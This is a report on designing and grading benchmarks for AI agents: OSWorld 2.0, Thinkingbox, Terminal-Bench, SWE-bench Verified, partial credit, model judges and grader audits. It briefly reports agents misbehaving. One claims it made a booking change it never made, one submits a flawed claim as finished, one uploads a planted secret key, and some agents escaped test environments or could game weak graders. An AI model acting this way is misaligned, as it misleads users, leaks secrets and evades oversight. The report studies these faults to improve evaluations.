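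In ten of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent needs information that arrives only during the run. In one, it fills in a purchase order according to budget rules a manager posted in TeamChat. While it works, a message makes an exception for one item, and a later message raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that reads the channel only once will produce a wrong order, even if it carries out its original plan correctly.

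Scheduled messages add another part of the test that can break. Shi and colleagues found this in their Harbor version of GAIA2, another benchmark with simulated events. In all four tasks that reached human review, the software never sent the events that the grader was waiting for. Every run of these tasks timed out whatever the agent did, so the tasks looked extremely hard.

Six OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to ask a simulated user something. In one, the agent applies for a US visa document and should notice that the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, while the programme costs $18,000. If the agent asks for a better certificate, the user sends one, and the agent should notice that the new file's metadata looks suspicious. The simulated user must keep to a fixed set of facts because it might otherwise invent a document or give away the solution.

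OSWorld 2.0 tested this simulated user on situations from 20 tasks, and human reviewers judged all of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers reasonable. This shows that the simulated user answers sensibly when asked the kinds of question its designers expected. Real users also forget things, lose patience and answer a different question from the one the agent asked, which a fixed list of facts doesn't reproduce.

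### Running the agent

The harness can run outside or inside the sandbox. AISI runs its harness outside and uses it to send the model's commands into the sandbox, so everything that happens inside must go through the harness first. Other agents are finished products that run on the test machine itself. In MacAgentBench, for example, OpenClaw runs as an ordinary macOS application with direct access to the screen, files and command line. This setup is closer to how people use such products, but it puts more of the testing software within the agent's reach.

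In either case, some information has to be hidden from the agent. According to OpenEnv's documentation, the agent in the Thinkingbox benchmark can't see the grading rules, the passwords or the simulated user's private information. METR's documentation for Hawk, its software for running evaluations, explains how to isolate a hidden test set or a scoring service from the agent's network.

Testers also decide how much of the internet the agent can reach. Harbor's *Network Policy* describes three settings: full access, access to a list of approved addresses, and no access. The setting can change during a run, so a tester can install a coding agent with the network open, then block everything except the connection to the company that runs the model. Harbor does not run a task if the computer can't enforce the task's setting.

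Agents have left test environments and reached outside systems, as Ceylan recounts in *We tested the models, not the room*, so the environments must be isolated for safety as well as scientific reasons.

Cutting off all network access makes a run safer and easier to repeat, but it also removes something people use all the time at work. OSWorld 2.0 leaves the open web available for searching and browsing. Its bank and inbox are the same in every run, but search results can change, so the agent may find different information in two runs of the same task.

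### Clocks and software versions

A sandbox normally takes the date from the computer it runs on, so a task can break over time even if its files don't change. Suppose the company in the expense claim allows 60 days to submit a receipt. A claim that was valid when the builders wrote the task would be late two months later, but the grader would still count submitting it as correct. Builders can set the machine's clock to a fixed date, but then secure connections to live websites may fail, because a browser checks a site's security certificate against the clock. It is safer to write tasks whose answers don't depend on today's date.

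Software updates can also change the test environment. A Dockerfile that installs the latest version of a program may build a different container next month. Fu and colleagues had this problem on a larger scale when they adapted 63 tasks from macOSArena. A newer version of macOS had changed the menus and scripting commands, which broke the old graders. They had to check every task and rewrite the graders.

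Saving the finished disk image instead of a recipe prevents such changes, but it makes the environment hard to modify. The original OSWorld came as a disk image with no recipe, so Zhou and colleagues had to work out which programs it contained and how they were configured before they could build their container version.

Each official release of OSWorld 2.0 lists the exact versions of its tasks, website code, test software and system images. When the makers correct a mistake, they publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Their rule is to compare scores only within a release.

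### Keeping the final state and resetting

The grader needs access to the machine in the state the agent left it. In Harbor, the tests can run in the agent's container and check, for example, that a web server is still running. But anything the agent changed or broke there can also affect the tests.

Since May 2026, Harbor has let testers grade in a second, clean sandbox instead (Harbor, 2026). It copies over only the files that the task names in advance. The grading software is already installed there, out of the agent's reach, but the tests cannot inspect programs running in the agent's sandbox. The method therefore suits a task that ends in a report better than one that ends in a working server.

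In desktop tasks, an agent can finish a spreadsheet on screen without saving it, so a grader that opens the file will read the old version. Whether this should count as a failure depends on the task, but a user who asked for the file would probably say it should.

After grading, the tester has to remove every trace of the run. An agent asked to file an expense claim, for example, would face a different task if the claim were already in the portal. With containers and copy-on-write layers, the tester can delete the used copy. The websites in OSWorld 2.0 need another method because several agents may use the same site at once. Each agent's browser has its own identifier, and the site stores separate data and uploaded files for each identifier, which a reset can delete.

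Sometimes the sandbox itself crashes, and the final state can't be used to judge the agent. Thinkingbox reports these crashes separately and never counts them as failed tasks.

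## How does a program decide whether the work was done?

When a run ends, the grading program examines what the agent left behind. It can read a spreadsheet cell, look up a database record, run a project's tests, or send a request to a web server and check the reply. It usually ignores the agent's own account of its work, because an agent can report success when it has failed.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example from ThinkingBox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks from August 2026. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would count the run as a success. The grader instead checks the booking and the support ticket.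 The agent passes only if the request is on the booking and the ticket is marked as solved with the correct resolution.

### Checking the result instead of the route

A grader could also compare the agent's actions with a known correct sequence. For the quiet-room request, the sequence might be to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket. But an agent could read the ticket first, skip the profile, or repeat a lookup after a temporary error, and still add the request to the booking. A grader that required exactly those four actions in that order would fail all three runs.

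*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which introduces Thinkingbox, removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's sequence of tool calls. OSWorld 2.0 also lets the agent work in any order, and its graders test the final state against every checkpoint.

The final state doesn't record everything, though. Suppose an agent handling insurance calls should confirm a caller's identity before changing a policy. If it skips this step and the caller is genuine, the records may be the same as if it had asked. To grade the step, a builder has to make it leave a trace in the records or add a check on the agent's actions. Microsoft allows action checks where a task requires or forbids a particular action.

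An agent can reach different final states on different attempts at the same task, even when the grader is deterministic. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one run may open the inbox first and another the bank account, and a small early difference can lead to a different claim. In Thinkingbox, another language model plays the user and may phrase its answers differently each time. The same model often passes on one attempt and fails on another, although every attempt at a task starts from identical records and is graded by the same checks.

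### A grader for the expense claim

*OSWORLD 2.0* describes one run of the expense claim in detail. The user attended an AI conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to be reimbursed. One receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the room, $260.61 in service fees and $247.38 in taxes, for a total of $2,353.99. The reimbursement guideline assigns account code 10120 to conference airfare.

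A simplified grader for this claim could make five checks:

1. **Submission:** the portal's database contains a new claim, and its status is "submitted".
2. **Amount:** the claim gives $2,353.99 for the Menlo Park stay. An agent that copied the room price would have entered $1,846.00.
3. **Account code:** the line for the flights has code 10120.
4. **Evidence:** the claim has the required attachments, and they contain the receipts.
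5. **Nothing else changed:** every other record matches a copy from before the run. The agent hasn't filed a second claim or altered the old expense report.

The first three checks are simple lookups. The evidence check is harder, because a file with the right name can have the wrong contents. In the run that *OSWORLD 2.0* describes, the agent attached all three required documents, but some images inside them were missing. A grader that only counted files would have given full credit for the evidence.

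For the last check, the builder has to list the fields that are allowed to change. Opening an email may mark it as read, and the portal may log the time of each visit. A grader that compared every field would then fail any agent that did the job.

### Wrong, missing and extra changes

Thinkingbox applies the same idea to a company's whole set of records. For each task, the builders prepare the database as it should look at the end. The grader first compares a hash of this database with a hash of the one the agent left. A hash is a short code computed from all the records, and it differs if the records differ. If the hashes don't match, the grader compares the databases field by field to find the mismatch.

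Li, Ko and colleagues distinguish wrong, missing and extra effects. If a customer asks for a refund on one item and the agent refunds another, the database contains a wrong effect. If the agent issues the refund but never creates the compensation record that company policy requires, an effect is missing. If it opens a second support ticket for the same problem, the duplicate is an extra effect. Any of these fails the task, as the scoring formula shows:

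*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

Each *c* is the result of one check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a single failure makes the product zero.

A grader can also catch extra effects by comparing the sandbox before and after the run. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks in business software, takes a snapshot at each point and computes the difference. The agent passes if the difference contains the expected change, and the grader can also detect whether the agent modified or deleted something unrelated.

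Comparing the records with a single correct end state makes grading strict, but it limits which tasks a benchmark can include. A company could often reasonably resolve a complaint with either a refund or a replacement. Thinkingbox excludes such cases because its grader would fail one of the two good answers.

The comparison also misses anything that isn't in the records. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the grader doesn't check the agent's final message. It fails an agent that promises a quiet room without booking one, but passes an agent that makes the right change and then describes it wrongly to the customer.

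Other benchmarks don't always penalize the agent for side effects. OSWorld 2.0 has eight safety checks, for problems such as leaked passwords and damaged documents, but reports them separately from the task score, so an agent can cause harm and still get a perfect score. In one task, the agent has to complete a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. Claude Sonnet 4.6 uploaded code containing a secret access key that the builders had planted as a test, even though it had opened the file and seen the key earlier in the run. It got a full score of 1.0, though a user would probably not call the job well done.

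### Inside or outside the agent's machine

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a set of 46 terminal tasks from Tencent and several universities, runs its grader inside the agent's container. As with Harbor, this lets the tests inspect running programs but exposes them to anything the agent has changed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that need access to the container, such as whether a service responds on the expected port or whether the experiment scripts run without errors.

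*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 138 tasks such as building games and websites, moves the agent's work twice before scoring it. For example, the agent builds a board game in its own workspace. The system copies the code to a separate container, where a script clicks on the board and records the screen. It then sends the code and recordings to a third location for scoring.

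Thinkingbox never gives the agent access to the machine that holds the records. The agent can only call a fixed list of tools through an intermediary program. After the conversation, the harness collects the changes with a separate command that the agent never sees. This protects the grader well, but it only works for jobs an agent can do entirely through such tools.

### Partial credit

On Thinkingbox, an agent either passes a task or fails it. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench divides each task into subtasks, scores each one between 0 and 1, and takes a weighted average:

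*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

Here *r*ₖ is the score on subtask *k*, and *w*ₖ is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but the builders give the final goal more weight when they think it's necessary.

Suppose an agent submits the expense claim with the right amount and account code and changes nothing else, but leaves out the receipts. It passes four of the five checks, so with equal weights its partial score is *R* = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1) / 5 = 0.8. Its binary completion score is 0 because one check failed. If an agent got these scores on every task in a benchmark, it would have an average partial score of 80% and a completion rate of 0%.

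Li, Li and colleagues use three types of check. A binary check gives 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether all of a program's tests pass. A tolerance-based check gives full credit for a number close enough to the correct one and less credit as the error grows. Suppose an agent has to reproduce a published accuracy of 90%, with full credit for an error of up to one point and none for an error of 11 points or more. A result of 84% is six points off, halfway between those limits, so it would score 0.5.

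A repeated-episode check runs the same kind of challenge many times and bases the score on the share of successes. In a game, this could be the share of levels that the agent's program wins. This tests the program's reliability better than a single level, which it could win by luck.

Agents can see some of the tests for these tasks, so they might write code that passes only those tests. The visible tests therefore cover only basics, such as file formats and a few simple examples, and carry little weight. Most of the score comes from hidden tests that use harder versions of the input, with changes such as renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images. An agent that memorised the visible answers would fail most of the hidden tests.

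The grader generates many of these hidden cases when it runs. To remain deterministic, it has to generate the same cases for every agent, for example by using a fixed random seed. Otherwise one agent could get easier cases than another.

### Is nearly finished work worth anything?

The best argument for partial credit is that it reveals differences between agents that almost never finish. Li, Li and colleagues ran 17 models on the 46 tasks (782 runs) and counted a score of at least 0.95 as a pass.

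| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass (0.95 or more) | 50 | 6.4% |
| In between | 491 | 62.8% |
| Almost no progress (below 0.05) | 241 | 30.8% |

Binary grading would treat the 491 runs in the middle the same as the 241 that achieved almost nothing. At the strict threshold of 1.0, ten of the 17 models complete no tasks, so partial scores are needed to rank them. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 has a pass even at 0.95, but Kimi averages 0.25 and came close to passing five times, while Grok averages 0.10.

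Partial scores can also help explain why an agent failed. In 14 runs, the agent stopped on its own with time left and a score between 0.75 and 0.95. The paper takes this as evidence that agents are bad at checking their own work, which is plausible. But seven of the models stopped on the same task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, so that task's instruction may have left a requirement unclear.

Pass rate and average partial score don't rank the models in quite the same order; their rank correlation is 0.74. Some of the disagreement could be due to chance, because 14 of the 17 models passed three tasks or fewer, so one lucky run could move a model up several places.

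OSWorld 2.0 gives evidence for the opposite view. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that strong agents all get partial scores between about 41% and 54%, while their completion rates range from 8% to 20%. In percentage points those two ranges are about equally wide, so they don't prove much. The individual results are more convincing:

| Agent | Actions per turn | Partial score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
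| Claude Opus 4.8 | several | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | several | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | one | 49.3% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | one | 49.1% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | several | 48.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | one | 41.5% | 8.3% |

The four middle rows have almost identical partial scores, but their completion rates differ by up to 5.5 points, or about six tasks out of 108. Chance could account for some of that difference, but partial scores alone would not show that Opus 4.7 completed more tasks than GPT-5.5 with several actions per turn.

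Much of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from how often agents finish. The average model on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench passes 6.4% of the tasks, so completion rates do little to distinguish models. The study tested no Claude or GPT-6 series models, so the completion rates of stronger agents might already differ more. On OSWorld 2.0, the best agents complete enough tasks for the rate to be informative.

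Completion also matters more to the user in many tasks. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the user is afraid of spiders and wants the agent to black out every spider in a video of a game. The agent covered most of them, but about 8.5 seconds in, it put the black box on the right while the spider was on the left. The run scored 0.69. For this user, a video with one visible spider may be no better than the original, and could be worse if they trust that the spiders are gone.

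The expense claim is less clear-cut. The run in *OSWORLD 2.0* scored 0.76 because the claim was missing images and had an error in the location for the daily allowance. A user who knew about these mistakes could fix them and still save over an hour of work. But the agent submitted the claim as if it were finished, so the user might not find out until the finance office sent it back.

Strict completion can be too harsh, however. A single faulty checkpoint is enough to fail a correct run, and even a reliable agent can miss one of many checkpoints. An average OSWorld 2.0 task has 27, so an agent with an independent 97% chance of passing each would complete only about 44% of such tasks (0.97²⁷). Actual results within a task are far from independent. If the chance were 55% per checkpoint and the results were independent, an agent would almost never complete a task, yet Opus 4.8 completed about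 a fifth of them. Agents therefore tend to get some tasks entirely right and fail many checkpoints on others.

A pass rate means little unless the benchmark states its threshold, because some benchmarks let a task pass without meeting every check. Grok 4.5, the best model on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, passes 13 tasks at a threshold of 0.95 but only nine at 1.0. AgencyBench counts a task as passed at 60%. The expense claim, with a score of 0.76, would pass under that rule but fail on the other two benchmarks.

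### Who chooses the weights?

A partial score depends on the weight of each check, which the task builders usually set. In OSWorld 2.0, two annotators who didn't write the grader do the task themselves and check that the weights are balanced. The team also watches several agents attempt the task to look for gaps. This catches obvious mistakes, but the annotators are still guessing what a finance office or a video editor would care about.

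The same run can get very different scores under different weights. The claim without receipts scored 0.8 when all five checks had a weight of 1. If the evidence check had a weight of 4, the score would be 4/8, or 0.5. Even 0.5 might be too high for a finance office that never pays a claim without receipts.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because someone still decides how to divide the task into checks. If the builder split the evidence check into three, one for each document, evidence would make up three sevenths of the score instead of one fifth. The score for the claim without receipts would drop from 0.8 to about 0.57, although nobody had deliberately given evidence more weight.

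Some checks also pass before the agent does anything. On the expense claim, an agent that did nothing would pass the check that nothing else changed and score 0.2. Under binary grading it would still fail the task, because it would fail the other four checks. With partial credit, the builder has to remove these points, for example by counting this check only after the agent has submitted a claim. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that its reviewers check whether each checkpoint reflects meaningful progress.

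Binary completion needs no weights, but the builder must still choose which checks to include. Failing a minor formatting rule that would be worth 2% of a partial score can make the whole task count as incomplete.

### Where model judges remain

In the quiet-room task, the agent must also tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee the room. Because the agent can word this in many ways, a search for one exact sentence would fail good answers. Thinkingbox uses a model judge for this part, to check only whether the response says that the preference is subject to availability. The database comparison still determines whether the agent made the booking change.

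Only 30 Thinkingbox tasks have such a question. Li, Ko and colleagues chose not to add one to every task because they wanted the main score to stay deterministic, and a model judge can give different verdicts on the same answer. As a result, an agent can misdescribe its work on the other 477 tasks and still pass.

In OSWorld 2.0, model judges decide 11.53% of the score by answering yes-or-no questions. The builders tested each judge's instructions on examples people had labelled correct or incorrect, including incorrect results that looked almost right. They kept only the instructions that consistently produced accurate verdicts.

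The paper also compares four judge models with human verdicts on 20 tasks, using three different states of each task. The judges agreed with people on 93.0% to 98.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the benchmark uses, did best. Judgements about text were generally more reliable than judgements about images, which is a drawback because images are one of the main reasons for using a judge.

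Even 98.5% agreement can cause problems when a task counts as complete only if every item passes. If a task had ten judged items and the errors were independent, the judge would make at least one mistake on about 14% of runs. Mistakes would affect a partial score much less, since each would change only one item.

AgencyBench uses model judges more heavily. A program scores tasks that have a checkable answer. For games and websites, one model scores the code, another scores the screen recordings, and the final score is the average of the two. On 50 tasks, Li, Shi and colleagues found a kappa of 0.93 between the judges and human experts. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The overall agreement is strong, but it doesn't show how well the judges handle the hardest visual details.

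The choice of judge can also bias the results toward some of the models being tested. On OSWorld 2.0, Claude Sonnet 4.6 is both the judge and one of the ranked agents. Narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room than open-ended marking for bias toward answers in the judge's own style, and the 11.53% share limits how much any such bias could change a partial score.

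## How are tasks checked before use, and which errors remain?

A deterministic grader makes the same mistakes on every run, such as rejecting a particular correct solution, so running the benchmark more often doesn't average them out. The builders have to find these mistakes before release, or someone else has to find them afterwards.

A false acceptance occurs when the grader passes work that doesn't meet the request. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the waypoints, an agent that saves a driving route through the same places passes, whether or not it was trying to exploit the incomplete check.

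A false rejection occurs when the grader fails correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem taken from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The model has to make Pylint's diagrams show the type annotations in Python code. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which appears in the original fix but not in the problem description, so a model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails with an import error.

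### The checks on OSWorld 2.0

Each OSWorld 2.0 task goes through three stages of checks. A coding agent first writes small tests that apply the scoring rules and run through the expected ways of solving the task. Two people then complete the task independently, and finally several strong agents attempt it. If a stage reveals a disagreement, the team revises the task or its scoring, and removes tasks that remain ambiguous or impossible.

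The generated tests can catch mistakes in the grading code, but they are based on the same scoring rules as the grader. If those rules omit walking, the tests probably will too. The human solvers are more likely to notice a missing file or an unclear instruction, and the trial runs can reveal solutions that the task's author never considered.

The team also searches for false acceptances, where an agent could earn credit by editing browser storage or a project's metadata without doing what the user asked. It searches separately for false rejections, where a good result loses points over harmless formatting. When a task has a limited range of valid results, the team loosens the check. Otherwise it narrows the instruction or drops the task, which probably removes some of the benchmark's most open-ended requests.

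These checks didn't catch everything, as the repairs in the August 2026 release show.

### What a reference solution proves

The easiest check is to run the reference solution through the grader. A pass shows that the task has a solution the grader accepts, but not that the grader would accept other correct solutions. The Pylint problem passes this check because its reference solution contains `get_annotation`.

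Another easy check is to submit no work, which should fail. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports both checks for 580 coding tasks. The reference solution passed on all 580, and an empty submission passed on one, which the researchers removed. But most agent submissions fall between a perfect answer and nothing, and neither check covers those.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, built test cases for this middle ground. They altered each task's reference solution to make near-misses that the grader should reject, for example by leaving out one step or shifting one value. They also made equivalent solutions that it should accept, for example by adding a harmless lookup.

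One study tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, on cases that included empty runs and near-misses. On 89 tasks, the grader got every case right. On 33, it rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. On the other 24, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison. On 23 of those, that comparison alone determines the score, so the agent gets full marks.

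No τ²-bench grader rejected an equivalent solution. This is only limited evidence that the graders accept valid alternatives, because the equivalent solutions differed from the reference solutions by just one extra lookup.

### Removing part of the solution

Huang and colleagues tested the graders of their 105 deep terminal tasks in a similar way. They accepted a task if its reference solution passed every segment in a fresh container, and then replayed the solution with parts missing. When they ran a segment's checks before its work had begun, the checks failed, as they should, in 601 of 602 cases. Leaving out only the key step also made the checks fail in nearly every case. When they removed an event the goal required, such as restarting a service, the checks failed in 158 of 165 cases. The researchers didn't count a crashed grading script as a correct failure.

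The agent that generated the tasks was told to make the checks fail in the first two situations, but it never saw the results of these replays, so it couldn't adjust the checks to suit them.

Other rules aimed to keep graders from rejecting correct solutions. Checks test the running software, for example by sending a request to a server, rather than looking for a particular command or setting. If a requirement has two defensible readings, the grader should accept both. Every name that a check relies on must also appear in the instruction, a rule that would have excluded the Pylint problem.

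The replays don't show how well those rules worked, because no replay tested a correct solution that used a different approach. The only evidence comes from passes by other models, and some tasks have no such passes. Of the 90 tasks with valid results from all six models, 29 had no passes. Those tasks may be very hard, or their graders may reject everything except the reference solution.

Removal tests on other benchmarks gave worse results. Zhang and colleagues tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose hand-written graders they consider the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution, and on 36 of 106 tasks at least one incomplete version still got full marks.

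A person has to review such results, because removing part of a solution doesn't always make it wrong. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders accepted 44 of 133 shortened or damaged versions of the reference solutions. Of these, 34 still met every requirement, in some cases because the missing line only printed a message. The other 10 were false acceptances, spread across 6 of the 33 tasks that the researchers could test.

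### What audits of published benchmarks found

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns the known problems into a checklist covering how a benchmark reports its results and two kinds of validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes a run if and only if the agent has succeeded. The checklist's items include whether the builders clear old data between tasks, whether an automatic solver can complete each task, and whether the grader recognises every final state that counts as success.

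They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flawed task validity in seven, flawed outcome validity in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. In the original OSWorld, changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench. The problem persists in the newer τ²-bench, where Zhang and colleagues found idle passes.

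The count of seven out of ten shows that flaws are common but doesn't measure how serious they are. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the flaws in WebArena inflated scores by only 1.4 to 5.2%.

Builders can also use the checklist to disclose weaknesses in their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to a new benchmark and identifies the lack of a human-researcher baseline as the main gap.

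SWE-bench Verified shows how much careful human review can miss. In 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI chose 138 of those 500 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests were too narrow and demanded one particular implementation, as in the Pylint problem.
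- In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description never mentions. One problem comes from a code change that fixed three bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The description covers one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the overall rate would be 16.4%.

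Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, which leaves about 22 failures in 500 problems, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 faulty ones. OpenAI attributes such passes to models having seen some of the problems and fixes in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from a later version of the software.

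OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has some of the same faults. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* describes SWE-bench Pro graders that require exact log-message formats the instructions never specify.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, has many errors in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues had a language model read about 43,000 lines of grading code, covering the 82 public tasks that can run without a display, and it reported 723 suspected defects. A second model, told to reject anything doubtful, kept 158. The researchers tested 70 of these by running a counterexample for each through the real grader. These tests confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. One test failed to run, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on the researchers' setup.

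The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks. Another 35 tasks have only suspected, untested defects, so 27 is the safer figure. In one task, the agent has to match transactions to customers, but the grader compares only five totals, so an agent that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks. Another grader gives zero for standard commands in SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

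Of the 158 suspected defects, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found mainly tests that were too strict, but it started from problems that a model kept failing, so it was likely to miss tests that accept wrong fixes. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found such lenient tests in 26 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

### How much a few bad tasks matter

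Each task counts for 2.2 percentage points of the completion rate on a 46-task benchmark and 0.9 points on a 108-task benchmark. The average model passes only about three of the 46 tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. If a faulty grader passed every model on a task they had all failed, the average score would rise by about a third.

The effect of grader errors also depends on how good the agent is. Let *s* be the share of runs in which the agent does the work correctly, *r* the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. The benchmark then reports:

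pass rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*a*

Suppose a grader passes 5% of failed attempts and fails 5% of successful ones. An agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time would score 14%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score 86%. The errors shrink the difference between the two agents from 80 percentage points to 72.

In practice the error rates differ between agents, which can change their ranking. For example, a task may fail only slow agents, or only those that choose a different function name. A task that fails every agent lowers all scores equally and doesn't change the ranking.

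Benchmark builders who select hard tasks also tend to select broken ones, because a task with a faulty grader can have a pass rate of zero. Harbor-Index began with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and kept those that leading agents mostly failed. An automated audit removed many broken tasks, but human reviewers still rejected about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. The final set has 82 tasks, many of them repaired.

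A model judge then reviewed 1,414 runs on the final set, and its verdicts matched the graders' in about 97% of cases. That figure overstates the graders' reliability because most runs were clear failures. Only 134 runs were genuine passes, so the 39 runs wrongly recorded as failures are a large number by comparison, though some of those errors came from faults in the test equipment.

### Repairs and versions

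According to *Terminal-Bench* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 came with a human-written solution and comprehensive tests. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of those tasks. Fixing faulty tasks makes a benchmark more accurate, but it also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine tasks relied on outside software or data that had changed since the benchmark came out, and that eight had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that didn't match their tests. One called for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for Spark SQL output.

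Most of the tested agents scored higher after the repairs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 12.1 points while running the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. So if a newer model scores ten points higher on version 2.1 than an older model did on version 2.0, it may still be no better.

The ranking changed much less. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958. The faulty version was still a good guide to which agents were better, though agents with similar scores could have swapped places.

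Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to show how each update affects old results. A change in the first number means that the instructions, the environment or the set of tasks has changed, so testers have to run the agents again. Regrading the old runs isn't enough, because an agent might have acted differently with a clearer instruction or more time. A change in the second number means that only the grading has changed, so testers can regrade the old runs. A change in the third number leaves the old scores valid.

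Version 4.0 required new runs because it fixed 19 tasks, removed eight and changed the time limits. The latest models solved two of the removed tasks every time. Removing such tasks lowers those models' scores, while repairing tasks that wrongly fail them raises their scores.

Scores on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* depend on which tasks are included. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of the 147 tasks in the first version and 43.4% of the 122 tasks in v1.1. Its score rose by about five points even though it passed slightly fewer tasks, about 53 compared with 56.

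Testers can also use different sets of tasks under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI runs *SWE-bench Verified* on only the 484 problems it has validated on its own equipment. Leaving out the other 16 could change a score by up to about three points compared with a run on all 500.

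## What do abstract tests of long tasks measure?

An abstract test avoids most of these grading faults because the program that generates an exercise can also compute its one correct answer. Working out which ability the score reflects is harder than grading the answers. The running sum is the simplest case because it is meant to test a single ability.

### The running-sum test

Any long task involves planning (deciding on the steps) and execution (carrying them out). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests execution alone by giving the model the plan and the knowledge it needs. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is a list of these words. In each turn the model receives one or more of them, looks up their values and adds them to its total.

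Here are three turns with one word each, using values from their sample prompt:

| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 0 + 88 = 88 |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 88 − 31 = 57 |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | 57 − 64 = −7 |

Suppose the model answers 67 in the second turn and 3 in the third. The third answer is wrong, but the model correctly subtracted 64 from its own earlier total. Sinha and colleagues therefore keep two scores. Turn accuracy counts the third turn as correct because it measures only the latest update, while task accuracy requires every answer so far to be right. The horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy drops below a chosen level, usually 50%.

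The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

The same models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they were given each number directly and had to add it to a running total. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping a running total while also looking up values.

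### From step accuracy to a horizon

A simple formula connects accuracy on one step with the length of task a model can finish. It assumes that the model gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that an error on one step doesn't affect the chance of an error on another, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of getting *H* steps right in a row is then *p* multiplied by itself *H* times. To find the length at which this chance equals a chosen success rate *s*, set the two equal and take logarithms:

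*p*ᴴ = *s*

*H* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*)

*H*ₛ = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At 99% accuracy per step, the 50% horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99), or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693 steps, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points in step accuracy makes the horizon about ten times as long. The illusion in the paper's title is that progress can appear to be slowing on short tests while the length of task a model can complete is growing quickly. By the same reasoning, METR's time horizons could keep doubling with ever smaller gains in step accuracy.

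The horizon also depends heavily on how often the user needs the task to succeed. If the user needs it to succeed 80% of the time, a model with 99% accuracy per step can handle only about 22 steps.

### Do errors stay constant and independent?

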